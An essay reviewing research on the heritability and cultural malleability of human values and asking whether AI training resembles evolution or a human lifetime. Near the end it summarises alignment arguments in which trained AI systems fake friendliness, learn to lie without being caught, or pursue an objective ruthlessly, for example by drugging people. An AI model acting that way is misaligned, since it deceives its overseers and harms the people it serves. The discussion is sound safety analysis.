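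Authoritarian parents passed on genes that inclined their children towards authoritarianism, and also created homes that encouraged it. This overlap, called passive gene–environment correlation, accounted for about 17% of the variation in authoritarianism after correction for measurement error. That 17% can't be credited to genes or upbringing alone, because it exists only when the two coincide. For social dominance the overlap was negligible, and experiences that family members did not share mattered much more.

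In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) studied authoritarianism and security in close relationships among Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71. They concluded that the two traits are separate and heritable, and that each shares genetic influences with trust and altruism. Some psychologists have long argued that harsh parenting produces authoritarian adults and that early care shapes how secure people feel in close relationships. If so, the same family experiences should link the two traits, and the study tested this. However, the twins had left home decades earlier, so the study might have missed effects of parenting that fade with age.

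### What can distort a twin study?

The best-known objection to twin studies is that identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins. Parents may dress them alike, and friends may confuse them. Byrnes explains in *Heritability: Five Battles* that this matters less than it seems. Suppose genes make some children defiant, their parents respond by being strict, and the strictness makes those children anxious as adults. Identical twins would be treated more similarly than fraternal twins, but only because their genes made them behave more similarly. Heritability includes this indirect effect by definition.

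The method goes wrong only if people treat identical twins alike because they are identical. Researchers have tested this with twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer thinks these tests generally support the method but still recommends some scepticism.

Twins may also influence each other. Card and colleagues studied the earnings of 44,500 pairs of American twins born between 1983 and 1990. The records did not distinguish identical from fraternal twins, so the researchers compared same-sex pairs, many of whom are identical, with opposite-sex pairs, who are always fraternal. They used non-twin siblings to allow for differences in how families treat boys and girls. They estimated heritability at 36% for earnings and 21% for the part of pay that depends on which firm a person works for.

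However, 11.4% of same-sex twins had worked for the same firm, twice the rate for same-sex siblings who were not twins. When the economists excluded pairs who had worked together, the heritability of earnings fell to 31%. The heritability of the firm's contribution fell from 21% to 7%, which was not reliably different from zero. Excluding these pairs may have lowered the estimates too much, since some twins could have chosen the same employer because they had inherited similar tastes. But the drop is large enough to suggest that some of the 21% came from twins following each other to the same firm.

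The same distortion could affect values, because twins can persuade each other about politics or religion. Kandler and colleagues found an influence on authoritarianism that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings. It was negligible at about age 15 and substantial by the twenties, when twins may talk more about politics or have the same politically active friends. They modeled this influence as equally strong in identical and fraternal twins. If identical twins influence each other more, some of that influence would look genetic.

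Interactions between genes can make the formulas overestimate heritability and hide the influence of family. If two gene variants affect a trait only in combination, identical twins always share the combination, but fraternal twins share it only about a quarter of the time. Suppose additive genetic effects account for 20% of the variation in some value, interactions between pairs of genes for 30%, and family environment for 5%. The correlation would be 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.55 for identical twins and 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.225 for fraternal twins. The formulas would then give a heritability of 65%, although all the genetic effects together account for only 50%. They would also give a family influence of −10% instead of 5%.

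People's choice of partners can make the heritability estimate too low. If authoritarians tend to marry authoritarians, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. The formulas then count some genetic influence as family environment. This matters especially for political values, which correlate at 0.58 on average between partners, according to a meta-analysis that Kandler and colleagues cite.

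Adoption studies avoid many of these problems by comparing adopted children with both their biological and adoptive relatives. Byrnes concludes from them that, within the range of ordinary middle-class families, the home a child grows up in has little lasting effect on adult personality. These studies have their own biases, since agencies do not place babies at random and few adoptive homes are very poor or abusive. They also show that some outcomes, such as whether a person goes to college, depend heavily on the home.

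Political and religious labels are another exception. Byrnes cites research in which families strongly influenced which party people identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were overall. Families also strongly influence which religion a person belongs to. Genes may therefore affect how much people value tradition, while family and neighbours determine which tradition they value.

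### Looking at the DNA itself

Researchers can also estimate heritability by measuring people's DNA. For years these estimates were much lower than those from twin studies, a gap that geneticists call missing heritability. One possible explanation was that the early methods missed many rare gene variants.

Wainschtein and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analyzed the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Across 34 traits and diseases, the DNA captured about 88% of the heritability they had estimated from family relationships. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points and rare variants for 20.

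This nearly closes the gap for many traits. But the comparison used estimates from various kinds of relatives, which are usually lower than estimates from twins. Most of the traits were also body measurements and blood tests, which may be a poor guide to values.

In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev points out a further difficulty. When researchers compare unrelated people, genetic differences can go along with differences in where and how those people grew up. In Wainschtein's data, the heritabilities of education and scores on a reasoning test were at first between 48% and 61%. Adjusting for ancestry and where people lived lowered them to between 32% and 34%, but barely changed the heritability of height.

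Comparing siblings within a family avoids this problem. Full siblings share half of their varying genes on average, but the exact share differs from pair to pair because each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If genes affect a trait, siblings who share more of them should be more alike. The largest such analysis of education, which combined about 80,000 pairs, estimated a heritability of 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. A Mexican study estimated −10%, with a standard error of 11 points. A negative estimate can occur by chance when the true value is small. The larger study's result is compatible with any heritability from zero to about 26%, so it leaves room for some genetic effect on education but makes a very high heritability unlikely.

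Gusev concludes that twin studies overestimate heritability roughly twofold. For the kinds of traits in the recent DNA studies, twin estimates average 50% to 60%, while the DNA methods converge on about 30%. He doubts that gene interactions explain the difference, because comparisons between siblings should detect many interactions, yet on average they give nearly the same result as a method that doesn't detect them. He thinks researchers have mistaken some of the twins' environmental similarity for genetic influence.

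Byrnes accepts that DNA studies may be missing some variants for height and blood pressure, but thinks personality is different. DNA explains a much smaller part of its twin heritability, and he attributes the rest mainly to gene interactions. In that case genes would matter a great deal to personality, but parents couldn't reliably pass on their effects. Gusev's averages do not refute this, because few of the traits behind them were psychological. Body mass index is an exception even among physical traits. Comparisons between siblings put its heritability at 39% to 55%, while the method that excludes interactions gives about 30%.

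A large study measuring values or personality in siblings could help decide between them. If Byrnes is right, it should find clearly higher heritability than DNA studies of unrelated people do. If Gusev is right, it should find about the same or lower. Until someone runs such a study, the twin figures for values are best treated as upper estimates. An average of 31% might turn out to be 15%, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

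In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer warns against looking for a single true heritability figure, because heritability differs between populations. He accepts that genes affect nearly every difference in human behaviour, but adds that researchers know almost nothing about how.

### Do heritable values refute shard theory?

In *The heritability of human values*, Geoffrey Miller (2022) argues that the twin evidence refutes shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of how simple innate rewards lead to complex learned values. He calls it a "relatively Blank Slate" theory and takes it to mean that people inherit a few crude rewards, presumably the same for everyone, and learn all their other values. If that were true, genetic differences should not affect abstract moral, political and religious values, but twin studies indicate that they do.

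He also points out that the heritability of many traits rises between childhood and adulthood. He would expect it to fall if genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience did the rest. He adds that brain scans show genetic influence throughout the brain, including the cortex, which shard theory describes as starting out largely random.

Pope replied that shard theory doesn't require everyone to have the same rewards. Belyaev could not have bred tame foxes if the founders all had identical reward circuitry, and Pope expects humans to vary too. Before looking closely at the research, his rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in values. He also thinks a reward-based theory should predict that heritability rises with age, since an artificial agent that learns from rewards behaves randomly at first, and its behaviour comes to reflect its reward function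 only as training goes on.

Byrnes gives a human example in the comments on Miller's essay. Suppose Alice has innate rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she grows up without hearing any, so she is not an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is likely to come across such ideas eventually, and they will stick. An identical twin who grew up elsewhere might come to the same views through different experiences. Byrnes admits he does not know what kind of reward could have this effect.

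Genes could also influence values through the settings of the learning system. Another commenter suggested that people inherit differences in curiosity, learning rate and age at puberty. A very curious child who matures late might spend years on books or machines and come to value knowledge without a gene for valuing it. As for the brain scans, both Pope and Byrnes already accept that genes affect the cortex's large-scale wiring and local structure.

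These replies succeed against Miller's main argument. Heritable values are good evidence that people do not all start with the same rewards and learning settings, but Pope and Byrnes never claimed that they did. But Pope also says that shard theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism and does not predict any particular level of heritability, so the twin studies cannot support the theory either.

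The argument about age is weaker on both sides than it first appears. Earlier studies found little genetic influence on conservatism in adolescence and much more after about 21, as Miller, Pope and Byrnes would all expect. However, Kandler and colleagues predicted the same rise for authoritarianism and social dominance but found no significant change between ages 15 and 27. Knafo and Spinath found that young children's values were already about as heritable as those in many adult samples.

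A critic in another discussion of *The heritability of human values* objected that heritability was the wrong statistic for Miller's purpose. Miller asked what other measure of genetic influence he should use, and the critic had none to offer. Identifying the genes involved and where in the brain they act might help, but researchers are nowhere near being able to do this. Evidence that the variants affecting political values worked mainly through the hypothalamus and dopamine system would favour Byrnes, while evidence that they created specific useful connections in the cortex would favour Miller.

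### Arms and robots

Even a full explanation of why people's values differ would not show whether a motive that everyone has is built in. Byrnes gives the example of how many arms people have. Genes direct the growth of arms, and nearly everyone has two. Most people with fewer lost an arm in an accident. If everyone had the same DNA, the number of arms would vary almost as much as it does now, so its heritability is low. A universal drive such as hunger could have low heritability for the same reason.

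Conversely, a trait can be heritable without being built in, like the wish to wear earrings in Block's example. About half of the variation in affinity toward robots may be genetic, yet no genome contains instructions for liking robots.

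## How far can culture and upbringing change what people want?

Heritability is also a poor guide to how much a trait would change if people grew up differently. Twin studies put the heritability of height at about 80% in rich countries. Yet South Korean women are 20 centimetres taller than they were a century ago, a larger gain than in any other population, according to *Fifty years of child height and weight in Japan and South Korea*. Koreans' diet and health changed over those four generations, which is too short a time for their genes to have changed much.

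Values can change in the same way. Suppose researchers score how much people value obedience in children on a scale from 0 to 100. In one generation the average is 70 and the variance, which measures how widely scores spread, is 100. Genetic differences account for 40 of that 100, so heritability is 40%. Then schools, jobs and television change, and everyone in the next generation scores 30 points lower than they otherwise would have. The average falls to 40, but the variance is still 100 and heritability is still 40% because everyone's score moved by the same amount. Genes contribute nothing to the gap between the generations, although it is three times the standard deviation within either one.

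In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen overlooked this possibility when he argued that, because IQ was highly heritable, social programmes could not narrow the gap in scores between White and non-White Americans. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, recall that Feldman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza responded with mathematical models in which a trait that parents merely taught their children could look highly heritable. Twin studies are partly protected against this error because fraternal twins, like identical twins, learn from the same parents as each other.

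### Values that changed within a lifetime

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries what they think is important or justifiable. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. National averages moved apart on 27 of 40 questions. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

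The divergence also appears among the 18 countries that took part in the survey at least five times, so new countries joining do not explain it. It seems to have levelled off in the most recent surveys. Researchers disagree about how widely values have changed. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis in which values favouring personal freedom rose in almost every country, fastest in knowledge economies. Jackson and Medvedev found little change in Asia and Africa on the questions where countries diverged most.

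Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, compared many American attitudes and found that views on same-sex marriage were among a few that had changed unusually quickly. In 1996, 27% of US adults thought the law should recognise such marriages. Support rose to 71% in 2022 and had slipped to 65% by May 2026, according to Gallup (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the views of Democrats and independents have stayed largely stable, while only 37% of Republicans now support legal recognition.

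Genetic change can't explain this, because many individuals changed their minds. Among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, support rose from 20% to 49% in the years after 2004, according to The Economist's *Talkin’ ’bout my generation*. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes*, found that from 2002 to 2018, people changing their minds contributed more to the acceptance of same-sex relationships than younger people replacing older ones.

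On most other issues, The Economist adds, American opinion has become more liberal mainly because younger generations have replaced older ones. Even this change is too fast for natural selection to explain. In twin studies, the heritability of social values averages 31%. At that heritability, according to the breeder's equation, parents would have to differ from their own generation's average by more than three standard deviations to shift the next generation's average by one. Breeding only from the top tenth, as Belyaev did with his foxes, produces a difference of less than two standard deviations.

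Approving of other people's marriages is an opinion that may require no action. The number of children someone wants is closer to a motive, because people organise their lives around it. Married women in Kenya wanted about seven children on average in the late 1970s and about four by 1993.

Television may have contributed to a similar change in Brazil. The Globo network reached different parts of the country at different times, and its soap operas showed mostly small families. In 2012 Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea reported that women had fewer births once Globo reached their area, a difference about as large as the one associated with 1.6 extra years of schooling. Parents in these areas were also more likely to name children after characters in the soap operas. The study measured births, not how many children women wanted, but the staggered arrival of the signal makes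 it better evidence of cause than a simple trend would be.

### What migrants keep and what their children lose

Migrants grow up in one society and live in another, so researchers can compare them with both. In 2012 Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris found that the values of Muslim migrants in Western countries were roughly halfway between those of their country of origin and their new country. This may be partly because people who choose to move to the West already had more Western values before they left.

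The descendants of immigrants provide a better test than immigrants themselves, since they did not choose to migrate. Francesco Giavazzi and colleagues studied the attitudes of Americans of European descent up to the fourth generation. Views on cooperation, premarital sex and children's independence approached the American norm fairly quickly. Deep religious beliefs, political orientation and some family values changed more slowly.

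Values that persist in the second generation could come from the parents' teaching or from their genes. Those that disappear by the fourth generation are more likely to have been learned. Marriage between groups complicates this inference, because a great-grandchild of Italian immigrants may have only one Italian great-grandparent.

### Boys whom doctors reassigned as girls

Sexual attraction seems much harder to change through upbringing, at least in males. Between about 1960 and 2000, many American doctors believed that a boy born with a severely malformed penis, or one who lost his penis in an accident, would be happier as a girl. They removed the boy's testes, constructed female-looking genitals and advised his parents to raise him as a daughter. Most of the boys in the published research had cloacal exstrophy, a rare malformation of the lower abdomen. Their bodies had produced normal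 male hormones before birth, but they were raised as girls.

In a 2004 study, William Reiner and John Gearhart followed 14 such children, aged five to 16. Eight identified as male. Four of them had said they were boys without knowing they had been born male, according to Beckman (2004). Five were living as girls, and three did not really consider themselves either. A review of 29 children with the condition, *Psychosexual development in genetic males assigned female* (2004), found that all those raised as girls had developed in some male-typical ways, and that nearly half had declared themselves male.

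These results concern gender identity, a person's sense of being male, female or something else. Most of the children were too young to provide much evidence about sexual attraction. Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science*, found seven published cases that reported attraction, two after surgical accidents and five with cloacal exstrophy. All seven were attracted only or mainly to females. If upbringing had given each of them even a 50% chance of being attracted mainly to males, this result would occur less than 1% of the time.

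That calculation assumes the seven are typical, and they may not be. Six identified as male, and patients who rejected their assignment may have been more willing to talk about whom they were attracted to. Several patients who still lived as female would not discuss the subject. One of the seven was only 11. Of the two accident victims, one had been raised as a boy for the first seven months and the other for the first 17. The parents also knew their child's original sex and could have treated the child differently because of it, though Bailey and colleagues doubt that subtle signals could outweigh surgery and years of being raised as a girl.

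A Brazilian case had a different outcome. *Female urogenital reconstruction in a case of sexual development disorder (46, XY)* (Manfroi, Lima and de Araújo, 2022) describes a patient with cloacal exstrophy who was raised as a girl and at 17 reported romantic interest only in males. Her parents had once disagreed about how to raise her, and she kept her testes until her early teens. One exception is not very surprising, because if 3% of males were attracted to males whatever their upbringing, the chance of finding at least one among eight would be about 22%.

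Together, the cases make it likely that something before birth affects whom males are attracted to. They do not identify hormones as the cause, because the children also had male chromosomes. Congenital adrenal hyperplasia helps to separate the two, since it exposes girls with two X chromosomes to high levels of testosterone in the womb. Bailey and colleagues report that these girls, whose families generally raise them as girls, are more likely than other women to be attracted to women as adults. But most are attracted only to men, so prenatal testosterone cannot be the whole explanation. *Gender identity outcome in female-raised 46,XY persons with penile agenesis, cloacal exstrophy* (2005) concludes from the wider literature that these hormones do not determine gender identity either.

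Genes alone don't determine sexual orientation. In the less biased twin studies, when one identical twin was not heterosexual, the other was also not heterosexual in only about a quarter of cases. Bailey and colleagues estimate heritability at 32%. The rest of the variation is environmental, but "environmental" here includes hormones in the womb and chance events in brain development as well as anything parents or friends do.

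Culture has a clearer effect on how people express their attractions than on the attractions themselves. Men attracted to men make up roughly 1.5% to 5% of the male population across a range of societies, including ones that differ greatly in their tolerance of homosexuality. In much of the West, gay men usually have relationships with each other. In Samoa, feminine males known as fa'afafine have sex with masculine men and would be appalled by the idea of sex with one another. Anthropologists have also described a few small societies where sex between men may be absent.

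### Kin, status and moral approval

Other social motives also recur across cultures. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting property. People treated the behaviour as good in 961 of 962 passages. The exception was in Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where people admired someone who openly stole from others as a display of dominance. The study shows that people widely approve of these behaviours, but it doesn't show how much they want to do them or how they rank them when two conflict.

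Care for kin has more serious exceptions. In the 1980s, Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found reports of infanticide in 39 of 60 societies. Parents most often killed a newborn when they doubted who the father was, when the baby was ill or deformed, or when the mother could not support it. These patterns suggest that circumstances can outweigh parental care, or prevent it from developing in the first days. Societies also differ in which relatives care for children. Among the Mosuo of southwestern China, men have traditionally helped raise their sisters' children instead of their own.

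Some communities have tried to weaken the bond between parents and children. Many kibbutz founders set up children's houses because they wanted the whole community to raise children. Parents, particularly mothers, increasingly objected, and by the end of the 1990s nearly every kibbutz had abandoned the arrangement. Kibbutz parents could always see how other Israeli families lived, so that example may have contributed to the failure, along with an innate drive.

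Status seeking is harder to observe where people condemn it. When the anthropologist Richard Lee gave an ox to the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, in the 1960s, they told him that it was thin and worthless. One man explained that they did the same to successful hunters, because a hunter who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, and they belittle his meat to cool his heart. The custom keeps status differences small, but people would hardly need it if nobody wanted to stand above the rest.

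### The same drives with new objects, or new motives?

One explanation of this pattern is that culture changes what satisfies a stable set of drives, and which drive people act on when drives conflict. A Kenyan woman in 1993 may have wanted her children to thrive as much as her mother had wanted hers to. If school fees had risen and more children survived, she could have pursued the same aim by having fewer children.

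In 1996 Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues had an accomplice bump into male students at the University of Michigan and swear at them. Testosterone rose by 12% among students from the American South, where men traditionally defend their reputation against insults, and by 6% among northerners. Cortisol rose by 79% among southerners and 33% among northerners. Both groups presumably had the same hormonal system, so upbringing seems to have altered how strongly an insult activated it. However, the groups were small, and southerners who go to college in Michigan may not be typical.

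The other explanation is that culture creates motives that are not part of any innate drive. An observant Jew, for example, will not switch on a light on the Sabbath, even when alone at home. In the twentieth century, rabbis debated whether using electricity broke ancient laws about fire and labour. When they decided it did, their followers came to want to avoid something earlier generations had never encountered. No innate circuit responds to light switches, and the motive spread to them through reasoning about a text, without each person having to be rewarded for leaving switches alone.

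Someone who favours stable drives could reply that the person wants to please God, their parents or their community, and that the text only explains how to do so. The two accounts are hard to separate because some learned wants outlast the reward that created them. If the person moved to a town where nobody knew or cared about the Sabbath and kept observing it for decades, either account could explain it.

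Researchers could get better evidence by changing a drive directly, as leptin treatment changes hunger. If they found a similar way to weaken the pleasure of approval, they could test whether religious or political commitments weakened with it. They could also teach children rules that differ in content, giving the same praise and explanation for each. If children adopted every rule equally readily, that would suggest culture can create motives fairly freely. If they readily adopted rules about harm or loyalty but resisted arbitrary ones, that would suggest innate drives limit what culture can teach. Monkeys show a similar bias, learning to fear snakes more easily than flowers.

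### Celibacy, martyrdom and abstract causes

Some people give up sex, safety or their lives for an idea, which seems to satisfy none of the familiar drives. Celibacy is the easiest case to reconcile with a fixed list of drives, because a vow doesn't remove sexual desire, and other wants just seem to outweigh it. Monks and priests have written for centuries about struggling with that desire, and monasteries have rules to keep temptation away.

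Families may also benefit from a member's celibacy. In 2022 Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues reported that men in Tibetan villages in western China had more children if they had a brother who was a monk, probably because there was less competition among brothers for family property. Parents there usually sent sons to monasteries when the boys were young. This helps explain why the custom persists, but not why a grown monk keeps his vow.

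Martyrdom may draw on loyalty to kin. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries in 2011 and asked which group they felt most bonded to. Among frontline fighters, 45% chose their battalion over their own family, compared with 28% of those in support roles. Shared danger may have led the fighters to treat their comrades as brothers, extending an old drive to new people. But men who already felt such loyalty may have been more likely to volunteer for the front.

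Some people die for a belief without comrades beside them. The Nazis offered to release imprisoned Jehovah's Witnesses who signed a declaration renouncing their faith, and most refused. Their commitment cannot have been a means to ordinary comfort or security. A 2007 survey experiment by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues provides similar evidence. They described possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and Palestinians. Among participants who considered the land or the right of return sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence, whereas a symbolic concession by the other side reduced opposition.

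A wish for approval could still explain this, because a person who sells something sacred expects contempt. Byrnes's Approval Reward might work even when the admired person is absent, dead or divine, since it depends on imagining how that person would feel. A short list of drives could then account for the Witnesses too. But nearly any cause has some admired figure behind it, real or imagined, so devotion to a cause cannot test the theory until researchers can measure approval reward separately from that devotion.

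## Does the evidence favour comparing AI training with a human lifetime or with evolution?

People can acquire a devotion to a cause, or an aversion to switching on lights on the Sabbath, within one life and with no change in their genes. Pope and Turner think AI training resembles this kind of learning much more than it resembles natural selection. Their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Genes specify a person's learning machinery and reward signals, but few of the particular things an adult wants.
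2. Learning during life fills in those wants.
3. Developers specify a model's architecture, learning rule, data and training objective, but not its weights.
4. Training fills in the weights, including whatever makes the model act as if it wanted things.
5. Training a model therefore resembles one person's development, and how people acquire values is better evidence about AI than how evolution produced people.

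### How well the premises hold

The claim about genes fits the cortex better than the whole brain. The cortex has few cell types, and the genome is too small to list its connections. But the virgin male mice cared for pups when they could not detect the pups' scent, so they already had circuits for parental behaviour, not just a signal for teaching it. A newborn brain may therefore be like an untrained network attached to a small finished program, a view Byrnes would share.

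There is good evidence that animals and people learn some of what they want. Male lambs raised by goats grew up to court goats, and many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage as adults. But innate circuitry continues to influence motivation. Rats that had learned to hate a lever were suddenly drawn to it when they were short of sodium. In most published cases, boys who were reassigned and raised as girls still grew up attracted to females. Values can be heritable and still be learned, as Pope and Byrnes have argued.

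Developers have more control over a model's training than genes have over a child's learning. Genes bias a child's experiences, for instance by making newborns turn towards faces, but family and strangers supply most of the content. A developer chooses both the objective and the data, which should make a model's values easier to influence than a child's.

Training sets a model's weights, which start out random, much as Byrnes thinks the cortex does. The comparison with a human lifetime is weaker once training ends. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* points out that deep learning has separate phases for training and use, whereas people learn as they act. Human wants also change without learning, for instance at puberty or between meals, and nothing in an ordinary language model corresponds to this.

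### Where the evolution analogy breaks down

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to argue that training an AI for a goal need not produce an AI with that goal. Selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. They expect the motives of a very capable AI to be similarly hard to predict. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

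Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent changes every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They compare selection to training a program that then trains a network, so the final network's unexpected habits are not surprising. They run an AI company, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but their point about the genome is sound.

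Pope adds that evolution discards nearly everything animals learn. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he describes a generation that takes many billions of learning steps and then dies, after which selection slightly changes the balance of traits. AI developers, by contrast, don't delete what a model has learned after each small improvement to its design.

Some people predict a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities improve suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. They often cite the sudden rise of humans. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope attributes that rise to culture, which let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned. He estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived. A model keeps much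 of what it learns from one training step to the next, so it has no comparable loss to overcome.

Byrnes draws a less comforting lesson from the same history. People invented science and industry without training data on either, using brains of the same design as their ancestors had in Pleistocene Africa. An AI that learned as people do might also go far beyond what its developers taught it.

### Would a bigger genome have made worse friends?

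Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, they estimate that selection could learn only a few bits per generation. Gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than selection could in a thousand generations.

They think this makes a genuinely friendly AI less likely. Our ancestors benefited from seeming like good friends, but a small genome could not hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simpler outcome of selection was people who really were friends. Gradient descent can instil an enormous number of patterns of friendly conversation, so it could produce convincing behaviour without any friendship behind it.

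Zador's group trained simulated cheetahs, which ran more normally when a compressed genome had built their networks. This suggests that a bottleneck can favour simpler and more general solutions. But it is weak evidence about friendship, and the human genome has also produced people who only pretend to be friends.

The book's basic point does not depend on a close match between evolution and AI training. If selection for reproduction produced people who want other things, then optimising a mind for a goal does not guarantee that it will have that goal. A comment in *natural selection vs gradient descent* calls evolution a perfectly good example of this and says other examples would also work. However, one failure cannot show how often training fails.

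Byrnes finds the same kind of failure within the lifetime analogy. He imagines a designer, Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have many descendants. She gave them a learning algorithm and some innate drives, including a liking for sweet food. That liking worked well on the savannah, but less well once humans invented ice cream.

Barnett and colleagues give an example with the opposite result. A person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so "You do get what you train for." That is often true of opinions, but in the published cases on sexual attraction, parents who raised reassigned boys as girls did not get what they trained for. This failure may not carry over to AI, because the parents were working against innate biases they could not change, whereas developers write the reward function themselves.

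Buckman's objection is harder to dismiss. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while a large model may train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many, including much of the text on the internet. Some researchers therefore compare a model's weights to a genome, and what it learns within one conversation to what a person learns in a lifetime. That comparison better explains the amount of data, but weights also store specific facts, such as the plot of *Hamlet*, which genomes do not. Pretraining probably combines some functions of evolution with some of childhood learning. Charlie Steiner, another commenter in *natural selection vs gradient descent*, adds that evolution may become the better comparison if future systems do a lot of meta-learning (learning how to learn).

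### If evolution did more of the work

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who criticised shard theory, thinks human nature includes many evolved preferences, emotions and values. If he is right, an AI with only a learning rule and a simple reward function would lack much of what makes people decent.

In a 2025 interview with Liron Shapira, *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, Miller said that evolution took tens or hundreds of millions of years to produce nervous systems that reliably helped genes spread. Even now, brains often pursue goals that do not lead to survival or children. He considers aligning AI with humanity "structurally analogous" and sees no reason why it should take only a few years. He puts the chance of disaster at 50%.

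The timescale comparison is the weakest part of this argument. Selection is slow because it acts once per generation, through a small genome. Even so, Belyaev's team changed how foxes respond to people within decades, though they started with farmed foxes. Gradient descent makes much more precise changes than a breeder can. Miller's other worry does not depend on speed. Human groups disagree about values, so an AI that faithfully served one group could still be terrible for everyone else.

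### One score or many drives

Human and animal rewards are much more varied than those in a typical training run. Even a mouse has separate brain circuits for hunger, seeking company and different parts of parenting, and hormones control when animals learn and want some things. In reinforcement learning, a language model typically receives a single score for each answer.

This difference makes it risky to predict an AI's values from human ones. The same learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on the reward. A human upbringing also doesn't make up for different innate machinery. Wolf puppies were less attracted to people than dog puppies were, even though the wolves had spent more time with people.

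Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to raising an AI like a child. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the book's supplement, they guess that people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe because their brains predict other people by using themselves as a model. An AI has no toes and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. They also think culture's effect on values depends on the brains it acts on. They credit the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God with helping to end slavery, but another species might have reacted differently to the same teaching.

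Byrnes accepts the lifetime comparison for what he calls brain-like AGI, a future system that would learn continuously from rewards and plan with its own model of the world. The comparison makes him more worried. He thinks general intelligence needs some innate drives, probably including curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to people and speech. Developers will have to provide these drives for the system to work, but it could work without compassion or guilt, which nobody yet knows how to program.

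Byrnes's evidence that intelligence does not require ordinary compassion comes largely from people with strong psychopathic traits, some of whom understand science, language and other people very well without caring whom they hurt. This is good evidence, but it does not show that intelligence can develop without any social drives, since Byrnes also observes that such people are more interested in manipulating people than toys.

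In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that planning and reinforcement learning turn harmless-sounding objectives into ruthless ones. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) A system punished for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught, because its developers can punish only the lies they detect. A system whose objective is a person's happiness might drug them. He says that anyone who worked with such algorithms before language models became dominant will recognise this behaviour. That experience is relevant, but those systems had not first learned anything about human life.

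### What the brain's rewards could teach engineers

Marblestone considers the same gap a reason to study the brain. He writes in Asterisk that a reward for survival or reproduction alone would come too late for a young animal to learn from. Animals therefore evolved many intermediate rewards, including ones for play and exploration, which prepare them for later life. He would like researchers to compare the brain circuits behind these rewards in related species with different social instincts, and find out which simple signals friendliness develops from.

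The details of a parental drive would matter, because an AI with only part of one might behave like the virgin male mice that worked to reach pups and then attacked them.

Marblestone acknowledges that Byrnes's theory of the brain may have little relevance to AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain guides its own learning might not be enough to guide a superintelligence.

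In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes discusses three ways that trying to align AI by giving it human-like social drives could fail. The AI might care about the wrong set of beings. Human honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power, which would not exist between people and a superintelligence. The AI's desires about the future might also eventually overwhelm its desire to behave well.

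Developers' freedom to choose the rewards in AI training could also be an advantage. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that human brains often reward cruelty, cheating and manipulation, and that parents cannot switch those rewards off. Developers can leave them out and reward better conduct than people usually manage, although they can reward only what they can measure.

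### Learning from what adults have written

Unlike an infant, a language model begins by training on the equivalent of millions of books. This text contains people's promises, apologies and arguments about fairness, so the model can represent honesty before it receives any reward. That removes part of the problem Turner described, that genes cannot specify a concept that forms later in neurons that can't be predicted in advance. Developers can describe honesty in words and train the model on the description, as Anthropic does with the document it calls Claude's Constitution. They can also have a second model judge whether an answer is honest.

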